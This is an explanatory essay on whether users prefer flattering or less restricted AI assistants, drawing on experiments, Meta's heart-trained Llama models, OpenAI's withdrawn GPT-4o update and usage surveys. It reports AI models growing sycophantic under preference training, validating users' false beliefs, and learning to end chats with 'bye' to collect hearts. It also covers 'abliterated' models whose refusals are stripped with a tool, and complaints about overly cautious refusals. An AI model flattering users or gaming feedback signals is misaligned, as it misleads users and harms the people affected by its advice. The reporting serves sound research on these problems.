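Almost half of PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness when they wrote instructions for an AI model, and nobody opposed it. Two years later, 530 of them returned for a second experiment and tended to rate models higher when they flattered them or agreed too readily. Studies of personal advice, reaction buttons and live product tests have mostly found the same preference, so preference training can make an assistant both more popular and less honest. The effect is moderate, though, and participants in the second experiment rewarded specific answers more than flattering ones.

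### Models trained on the participants' own ratings

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two new models on the ratings from 2023. Both started from a small version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and match human preferences, so the experiment compares only assistants and includes no raw model. One model learned from everybody's ratings pooled together. The other also learned a separate adjustment for each participant to tailor its answers to that person. Participants compared these two with the original Llama assistant and with a Llama assistant that received a written description of the participant.

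The experiment had four rounds, one on any subject and one each on personal values, controversy and emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants typed a prompt, saw an answer from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The researchers shuffled the models' positions and hid their identities.

Participants picked the personalised model first in 31.8% of rounds, the pooled model in 28.5%, the original assistant in 22.0%, and the assistant with the written description in 17.7%. These shares imply that in a two-way choice against the original, the personalised model would win about 59% of the time and the pooled model about 56%. After the longer conversations, participants rated the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points higher.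 They also said they would pay $0.43 more a week for the personalised model and $0.33 more for the pooled one, although they didn't actually pay anything.

Length explains part of this. The two trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the original assistant, and every extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.57. At that rate, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%. The odds actually rose by 46% for the personalised model and 31% for the pooled one. When the researchers controlled for length, the personalised model kept a clear lead, while the pooled model's lead shrank much more.

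To see what else had changed, the researchers had another AI model, GPT-5.4, score the four models' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy included avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend rather than a tool, such as by claiming shared experiences. The table's third column gives the difference in rating associated with one extra point on a trait, holding length and the other traits constant. The last column is the product of the two before it.

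| Trait | Change after training | Rating points per trait point | Rating points from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 | +1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 | +0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no clear effect | about 0 |

On average, participants rated the two trained models about 6.9 points higher than the other two. By this rough calculation, sycophancy accounts for a sixth of that gap and specificity for a third. Participants mostly liked the trained models for reasons other than sycophancy, but the training also made the models more sycophantic.

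These are correlations, and participants who already liked a model may have led it to flatter them more. When a participant became more agreeable, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next message. GPT-5.4 gave similar scores when the researchers ran it again, but that doesn't show participants would have called the same answers flattering.

Participants' behaviour also matched their stated preferences only loosely. In 72% of cases, the model they rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. But their favourite on measures like these matched their favourite by behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, in only 30% to 39% of cases.

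### Advice from a model that takes the user's side

That experiment couldn't isolate the effect of agreement because training changed several traits at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested agreement directly by giving people either a supportive or a disapproving answer about a personal conflict. They ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in the United States. By the time *Science* published the study in March 2026, they had added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

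Two of the three experiments used disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had said the poster was not. Participants imagined being the poster and read either GPT-4o's supportive answer or a version rewritten to agree with the other users.

In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The agreeing version took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do.

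The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored each item after supportive advice than after disapproving advice. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.46 |
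| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict. Half apologised or admitted fault after supportive advice, compared with three-quarters after disapproving advice. No one was apologising to a real person, but writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating.

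The agreeing chatbot had a modest advantage in quality ratings. Each participant used only one version, so nobody chose between the two. Judging by the margin of error in the real-conflict experiment, ratings typically varied by about 1.4 points from person to person. On that estimate, a random user of the agreeing chatbot would give a higher quality rating than a random user of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. That is similar to the personalised model's advantage in *PRISM-X*.

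A bigger problem is that the experiments had no neutral adviser, so the results don't show whether people liked the agreement or disliked being told that they had behaved unacceptably. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a neutral version is hard to write because people often read neutral answers as quiet approval.

The researchers also deliberately kept the real conflicts ambiguous, so nobody knew who was right. A chatbot that condemns everyone is no more honest than one that approves of everyone. The imagined conflicts are better evidence about flattery because other people had at least judged those cases and found the person at fault.

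Participants generally didn't seem to realise the chatbot was designed to agree with them. They described the agreeing version as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. A warmer, more human tone made no clear difference to how good they thought the advice was or whether they would return, which suggests they were responding to the verdict rather than to friendliness.

### When flattery puts people off

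People can recognise flattery when a questionnaire asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be high in sycophancy 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than those designed to be low in it. The gap was large for uncritical agreement and fawning, but much smaller for excitement, at 0.46. However, answering a questionnaire prompts people to look for flattery, and those who recognise it may not dislike it.

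Some users dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT, in which one person wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." Others lost motivation when they realised their confidence in their work rested on flattery. But only about 1.29% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, and some users defended the supportive style as a form of therapy. People who complain about flattery have noticed it, so their complaints are weak evidence about users who haven't.

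*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) suggests that flattery might backfire because users may find an assistant insincere, and trust it less, if it changes its position to suit them. This is compatible with the results on advice, where each participant used only one version of the chatbot and never saw it take someone else's side. A person who asked about the same argument from each side would be much more likely to notice the chatbot changing its position.

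*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeing AI with a neutral one that presented several views, a comparison missing from the experiments on conflicts. Its main finding, stated in its title, is about people's interactions with other humans. Someone could honestly rate the agreeing AI highly and still find it harder to talk to friends afterwards.

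None of this shows that people would rate subtle agreement lower in a blind comparison. Obvious flattery annoys at least some users, but agreement that sounds like a considered judgment can pass for good advice. If developers train on ratings, they may remove only the flattery that users notice.

### How feedback buttons and A/B tests work

Companies can also test new models on their own customers. The usual method is an A/B test:

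1. Software randomly gives some users the new version of the assistant, while others keep the old one.
2. It logs how both groups react. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.
3. Analysts compare the averages for the two groups and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
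4. Managers weigh the result against other tests and decide whether to release the new version.

Live product tests have two advantages over most of the evidence so far. Users bring their own tasks and have a stake in the answers. They are also randomly assigned a version, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the model.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the weak point in this evidence, because most people never press them and those who do may not be typical. If a version pleases half of its users, and 2% of the pleased users press thumbs-up while 1% of the displeased users press thumbs-down, two-thirds of the clicks will be positive even though only half of the users were pleased.

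An A/B test can handle this if people's clicking habits are the same for both versions, but a flattering version may change them. The applicant who is told the cover letter is "excellent" might want to reward the assistant, while the one who has just learned that it names the wrong employer leaves to fix it without clicking. The flattering version then collects more thumbs-up clicks even if both applicants were equally satisfied.

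The choice of measure also matters, because one version can win on clicks and another on accuracy or on how many people return. Users click within seconds or minutes, usually before they know whether the advice was any good. If the advice harms someone else, such as the friend who never gets an apology, the harm may not appear in the company's logs.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

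Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, give a rare detailed account of a live test. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of answers, often in emotional conversations or to say goodbye.

The researchers collected a million answers and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't, so an answer that got no reaction counted the same as one the user disliked. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train versions of Llama 3. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied.

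| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The hearts came from an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, and the helpfulness scores came from the reward model. The version with the most hearts was the least helpful by Meta's own measure, and safety scores fell too. The researchers favoured the version with a weight of 0.1 as a better balance.

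Hearts are rare, so these percentages describe small changes. A million answers from the first version would earn about 1,000 hearts, compared with 1,097 for the second and 1,280 for the third. The researchers calculated a plausible range of 0.7% to 19% for the 9.7% increase, and 19% to 37% for the 28% increase. These ranges are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, when one user may send many prompts and give many hearts. Chance could therefore explain the smaller increase, but it is less likely to explain the larger one.

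The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, though the answers did not get longer. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also learned to end conversations, because answers containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as average. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

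The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely send a heart when the assistant turns them down. The researchers tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset the problem. Similarly, a reward model trained on Arena's votes learned to score unsafe answers above refusals.

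Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But the most successful version raised the overall rate only from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a change that small would raise their odds of staying by about 0.02%. The test shows that Meta could train a model to get more hearts, but not that users were better off or more loyal.

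### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released its own flattering model, an update to GPT-4o. Lambert's example of a user who claimed to be a "god" and a "prophet" comes from this version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that the assistant's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse.

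Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It decided to launch based on the positive response from users, despite the testers' concerns.

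The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its second, it promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

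This episode is weaker evidence that users dislike flattery than people often claim. OpenAI didn't publish the A/B results, the number of complaints or the share of users who were unhappy. Users may have enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it within days. Most may have liked it throughout, while a minority disliked it intensely and said so in public. Or the average user may barely have noticed it, and OpenAI may have acted because of the model's responses to people in distress. The company did mention the risks of validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

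All three explanations fit a good A/B result followed by a rollback. But the episode does show that a model can do well in a live test with real users and its developer can still withdraw it within days as too sycophantic.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing and says some users had become attached to it.

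The users who complained wanted a milder version of GPT-4o than the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. OpenAI (2026) says they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". They did not give flattery as a reason. Warmth differs from flattery because a warm assistant can still point out the wrong employer's name, but a user who enjoys both may not separate them.

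OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates the model's support because it includes all users, most of whom couldn't choose GPT-4o after OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. If, say, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Subscribers also had to pick GPT-4o over newer models, and many people never change a default setting. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so even 0.1% could have meant hundreds of thousands of people.

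Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some of them were trying to recreate the model for themselves. A count of daily users doesn't capture how strong a small group's preference can be. In the same announcement, OpenAI also promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", so it was hearing complaints about caution as well as lost warmth.

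### Good ratings for conversations that can do harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for signs of longer-term harm in conversations with Claude. The researchers, most of whom worked at or with Anthropic, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the assistant or act against their own values. In one pattern, the assistant told users that their fears of persecution were justified. In another, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word.

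Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. In conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, the risk most often came from sycophantic validation and rarely from outright fabrication.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk and in every subject area. Users at least didn't seem to dislike these conversations, though nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

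Ratings were also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the user seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs. The researchers compared different conversations and didn't go back to the same users later, so the ratings don't show that people like the advice until they follow it. The classifiers also often used expressions of regret to identify the second group, so low ratings there are close to guaranteed.

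Preference training doesn't necessarily encourage such behaviour. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that could lead to a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of these 32 times, and a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness selected the best answers. This selection didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. Meta's reward model, which was trained only on hearts, had a much clearer bias towards pleasing the user. The outcome seems to depend heavily on which preferences a developer collects and what else it trains for.

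### Whether a regretted choice is a preference

Suppose the job seeker picks the assistant that praised their cover letter, sends the letter and then discovers that it named the wrong employer. Whether that choice shows a preference for flattery depends on what they wanted. If they wanted an accurate opinion, they preferred honesty but misjudged which answer was honest. If they knew the letter might have flaws but wanted encouragement before a deadline, they got what they wanted and regret the consequences.

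A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user mistook agreement for an impartial judgment or knowingly enjoyed it. The studies of advice suggest that the mistake is common, since many participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective. People who value a verdict because they think it is impartial would presumably value it less if they knew the chatbot had been instructed to agree. Participants learned of the instruction only after giving their ratings, so the experiments can't show how many would have changed their minds.

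Later regret is not a perfect test either. Good advice can turn out badly, and a person may blame the assistant for an honest message that ended a friendship. People may also never regret bad advice. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, so they had no reason for regret. If developers counted only regretted choices as mistakes, they would count users who never noticed they had been deceived as satisfied.

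A company that can set aside users' choices because they would regret them can also dismiss almost any preference it finds inconvenient, including a preference for fewer refusals. The loyal users who wanted GPT-4o back are hard to dismiss on these grounds. They had used the model for months and had a newer one available, so their preference was hardly a snap judgment. Some may have mistaken flattery for insight, but others may have known what the model was like and wanted it anyway.

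A developer would need evidence of regret from the users themselves before overriding their choices on that basis, such as a second rating a few weeks later, when they know how the advice turned out. The closest evidence in Anthropic's data is about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had written or coached. Many soon regretted it, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." There is no matching count of people who were glad they sent such a message.

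## Which assistants people choose to use

Which assistants people keep using is also evidence of what they prefer. Most Americans who use AI assistants rely mainly on ChatGPT or Gemini, both of which decline some requests. Uncensored models and companion apps seem to have a much smaller following, though some of their users are deeply attached to them. But people also choose assistants for their quality, price and privacy, so market share alone doesn't show whether users like an assistant's guardrails.

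### The mainstream market

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026, all of whom had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited them through Prolific and weighted their answers to match American AI users by age and education. A person's main assistant was the one that handled most of their tasks. The last column below shows the share who mainly used each assistant divided by the share who had used it at all.

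| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main assistant, as a share of its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 10.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the most permissive reputation of the eight assistants. About one in five respondents had used it in the past month, but only one in 11 of those relied mainly on it. If most people wanted fewer refusals above all else, more of Grok's users should have made it their main assistant.

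This is weak evidence because Grok also has guardrails. It refused most of the riskiest requests in the protein-design tests. People may also have disliked its answers or its image. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* mentions the controversy over Grok generating deepfake nudes of real people and children.

Zou reports no question about refusals or content limits. The only item on restrictions concerned employers who limit their staff's use of AI. The survey does show how much else goes into the choice:

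- **Habit and fit.** Four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. People who mainly used Claude gave the highest scores for how well their assistant suited them and the lowest for habit.
- **The task.** Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding, almost five times its overall share.
- **Employers.** Only 28% of Copilot's paying users had bought the plan themselves, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's. The rest had it through work or school, so they may never have compared its guardrails with anyone else's.

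Trust doesn't explain the market shares either. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Gemini, yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7%. Of the people who had heard of Claude but not used it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. Anthropic's reputation for caution evidently doesn't stop users from trusting Claude, but the survey can't show whether caution is why they trust it.

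### Better answers or fewer refusals

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, tried to separate how much good answers attract users from how much refusals put them off. They used votes from LMArena to build a discrete choice model, a statistical model used to estimate from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. Their model covers both whether users make a safe or a risky request and which assistant they choose, given that it might refuse.

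Researchers found that proprietary models, which companies offer only as a service, refused more often than open models but still had larger market shares because their answers were better. Open models competed mainly for risky requests, where users may choose a weaker model that answers over a stronger one that refuses.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a proprietary model competes with an open one and wins 75% of ordinary requests because it is better, but only 40% of risky ones because it often refuses them. If one request in ten is risky, its overall share is 71.5%. Now suppose a regulator makes both models follow the same content rules. The open model loses its advantage on risky requests, and if the proprietary model then wins 75% of those too, its overall share rises to 75%. For this reason, Kireyev and Vitorino warn that uniform rules could make the market more concentrated.

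These shares come from a model of the market, not from sales. LMArena's visitors pay nothing for each answer and don't know which models they are comparing, so price, brand and habit have little influence on their votes. The votes are therefore useful for comparing quality with refusals, but less useful for predicting which subscription people will buy. Open models are also not necessarily uncensored, since most developers who publish a model's weights have trained it to refuse some requests.

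The finding still weakens a common argument for guardrails, that people must like them because they use assistants that have them. Suppose 60% of users want their assistant to refuse less, but only 5% would accept worse answers in exchange. The strict assistant would keep 95% of its users, just as it would if everyone who stayed approved of its refusals.

### Uncensored models on people's own computers

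People who want no refusals can download a modified model and run it themselves. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) used keywords to search Hugging Face for such models and found 8,608 repositories, most of which hold a single model. The 20 modified models it tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. So the labels are broadly accurate, although the keywords included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models built for storytelling. 10a Labs, which counted only original models, found fewer than half as many.

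By September 2025, people had downloaded these uncensored models from Hugging Face about 43.1 million times. By comparison, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. Even if every download of an uncensored model had come from a different person, the total would equal only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. The true number of people is probably much smaller, because enthusiasts try many models and may download the same one again for a new computer. However, the total omits about a tenth of the repositories, for which Hugging Face had no download figures, and any models people got elsewhere.

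The number of uncensored models is an even worse measure of demand. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, says that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration changes the weights that lead a model to refuse. It used to take an expert, but a free tool called Heretic can now do it in a few minutes with two lines of instructions, so the number of models could have risen tenfold without any increase in demand. In the 2025 count, a single account hosted 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories.

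Demand for unfiltered models may be higher than their use suggests. Running your own model takes a suitable computer and some patience. The most common model size in the 2025 study was about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants, and many people who would like fewer refusals won't accept a much less capable model to get them.

Running a model at home also has advantages unrelated to refusals, since it costs nothing per message and no company sees the conversation. In Zou's study, people's choices between hypothetical subscriptions implied that they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. But someone who only wants privacy can download the ordinary version of the same model, so privacy can't explain why people pick the uncensored one. Comparing downloads of modified and original versions is therefore a fairer test than comparing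 uncensored models with ChatGPT. That comparison also suggests that only a minority of users choose uncensored models, though the downloads of ordinary models include bulk downloads by businesses for their own products.

Nobody can observe what people do with these models, because the models run offline. WYSU's examples include several people who said they made pornography, a crime forum user who wanted help with scam calls, and legitimate cybersecurity research. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, gave a political reason, objecting to "this very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable and saying that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate".

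### How much people use AI for role-play

Demand for looser filters is easiest to see in role-play. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use hundreds of models through one account. Open models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025, and role-play made up about 52% of their use. Programming came second, at 15% to 20%.

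The researchers, most of whom work at OpenRouter, suggest that people choose open models for role-play partly because they have fewer content filters. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because the researchers didn't see the conversations or any record of refusals. Role-play was also one of the cheapest uses per token, and people who write for hours have good reason to pick a cheap model.

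Role-play doesn't always need an unfiltered assistant either. Proprietary models still handled about 42% of it in the latest weeks of the study, down from around 70% in May 2025. The label "Adult" applied to 15.4% of role-play traffic, while nearly 60% fell under role-playing games. Combining these figures gives a very rough estimate that role-play made up 30% of OpenRouter's traffic and adult role-play about 5%. Some of the other role-play may have involved violence or other material that mainstream assistants restrict, so demand for looser filters could be higher than 5%.

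*Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 that OpenRouter offered in October 2025. The role-play figures therefore mostly cover models whose guardrails are lighter or easier to get around.

Many of OpenRouter's customers are developers, so they aren't typical AI users. Software sorted a sample of about 0.25% of their requests into topics. The sample came from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, so it probably overrepresents people who care about price. Tokens measure the amount of text rather than the number of people, so a few heavy users writing stories can outweigh thousands of people asking quick questions.

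Role-play and personal reflection make up a small share of ChatGPT use. Games and role-play accounted for 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a summary of OpenAI's 2025 study. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 11% for "Expressing", a broader category that covers reflection, exploration and play.

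These low figures surprised people who had read that therapy and companionship were the most common use of AI. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* traces that claim to a *Harvard Business Review* article based on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people are more likely to write about falling in love with a chatbot than about asking it for a recipe.

Role-play makes up only 0.4% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, but that is still 10 million messages a day. ChatGPT's filters also keep the figure down. People who were refused an erotic story had a reason to go elsewhere, and any messages they sent to other products don't appear in OpenAI's data. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people want this kind of role-play.

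The share of messages about companionship also differs from the share of people who use AI for it. In Zou's survey, between 28% and 38% of users in each age group said they used AI for companionship. That figure would include someone who confides in a chatbot once a month, even though they would add very little to a count of messages. Most companionship doesn't require a relaxed filter, because a lonely person can talk about their day with any mainstream assistant.

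### When Replika removed erotic role-play

People's feelings about a filter are easier to judge when a company adds one to a product they already use. In early February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes how a chatbot named Lily Rose started to rebuff a user named Butterworth, who had "married" it in the app after a three-year relationship.

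Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company didn't see how to keep the app unfiltered and make it "really safe for everyone". The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that Italy's data protection authority intervened in early February, and that users felt misled because the app's advertisements had promised sexual or erotic content. In late March, Replika let customers who had joined before February return to the old version.

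A later study, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), helps explain why the reaction was so strong. It found that active users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology. For these users, the filter changed the behaviour of someone they thought they knew, which is a much bigger loss than a refused request in ChatGPT.

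The episode is good evidence that some people want erotic role-play very much, because the filter changed while the app and its users stayed the same. It doesn't show how common that wish is, because Replika had attracted customers with suggestive advertisements, which made them far more likely than most people to object. There was also no comparison group, and neither the complaints nor Kuyda's statements show how many people cancelled. Some users may have objected mainly because they lost a feature they had paid for.

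### OpenAI's plan for adult content

OpenAI nearly tested the opposite change, loosening a filter on a mainstream assistant. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the company planned to launch the feature in December, moved it to early 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely in March. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

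Lack of user interest wasn't among the main reasons. Models that OpenAI trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, which engineers found hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time, a serious problem for a feature that has to keep children out.

Some investors doubted the commercial case for erotica in ChatGPT, seeing a "relatively small upside" compared with the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Their doubts were about revenue and would make sense even if tens of millions of people wanted the feature. If 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users wanted it, that would be 40 million people, enough to support several AI companion companies. But the other 95% wouldn't have asked for it, and OpenAI's business customers might not want their staff's assistant to be known for erotica.

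An optional adult mode would have been a much cleaner test than any comparison between products, because only one restriction would have changed while the assistant and its price stayed the same. OpenAI could have counted how many eligible adults turned it on and how many kept using it after the novelty wore off. The result would have applied only to sexual content, since someone who wants erotica may still want the assistant to refuse to help with a burglary.

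## How raters differ from ordinary users

Developers can't ask every user about every answer, so they rely on paid raters, visitors to comparison sites and, increasingly, other AI models. Site visitors can be much younger and better educated than the public, and many paid raters judge answers they don't need themselves. AI judges rate ethical refusals far more favourably than users do, so developers who rely on them may overestimate how cautious people want an assistant to be. But users are poor judges of harm to other people, and raters given instructions may judge it better.

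### Age, education and country

A large set of ratings can come from a few people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that only 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's published ratings from 2022, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

Public sites reach more people, but their users don't represent the general public. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that the data-labelling company builds from votes in its own chat app. The median user was 31, only 7.4% were 55 or older, and 88.6% had attended college or were still enrolled. Scale inferred users' education from their résumés. People don't normally submit a résumé to use a chatbot, so many of them may have some work connection with the company.

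*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) found that age affects which models people prefer. The three researchers, who work at Prolific, used the platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Their project, HUMAINE, drew similar numbers of comparisons from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics. Participants chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each to two unnamed models at once, then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower qualities.

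The researchers extended the Bradley-Terry formula to cover ties and differences between groups:

lead = A's strength − B's strength + adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics

P(A wins) = exp(lead) / Z, P(tie) = t / Z, P(B wins) = exp(−lead) / Z

Z is the sum of the three top lines, so the probabilities add up to 1. The value t measures how readily people call a tie. When two models are equally good, people call a tie 10% of the time if t is 0.22 and 65% of the time if t is 3.7. Because the adjustments are separate, the formula can isolate the effect of age from that of politics, even though every participant has both.

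On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of these differences are due to chance, because many lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably. But each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so chance should affect all three splits about equally and can't easily explain why age mattered most.

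A site with few older voters can therefore pick the wrong winner for the whole population. Suppose 55% of people under 55 prefer model A to model B, but only 40% of older people do. A would win 54% of votes with Showdown's mix of ages, but just under half if people aged 55 and over made up 35% of voters. HUMAINE corrects for this by weighting each group by its share of the census. Scale's report describes the users but doesn't include separate rankings by group, so it doesn't show how much a different mix would change the results. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that groups of voters on LMArena also differ substantially in which of two models they prefer.

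These differences concern quality in general, and don't show whether older people mind refusals more or less than younger people do. HUMAINE participants also judged which model was better on "trust, ethics and safety", but 65% of those comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Almost three-quarters of the conversations were requests for information, often about health, sport or cooking, and two answers on a topic like football rarely differ in safety.

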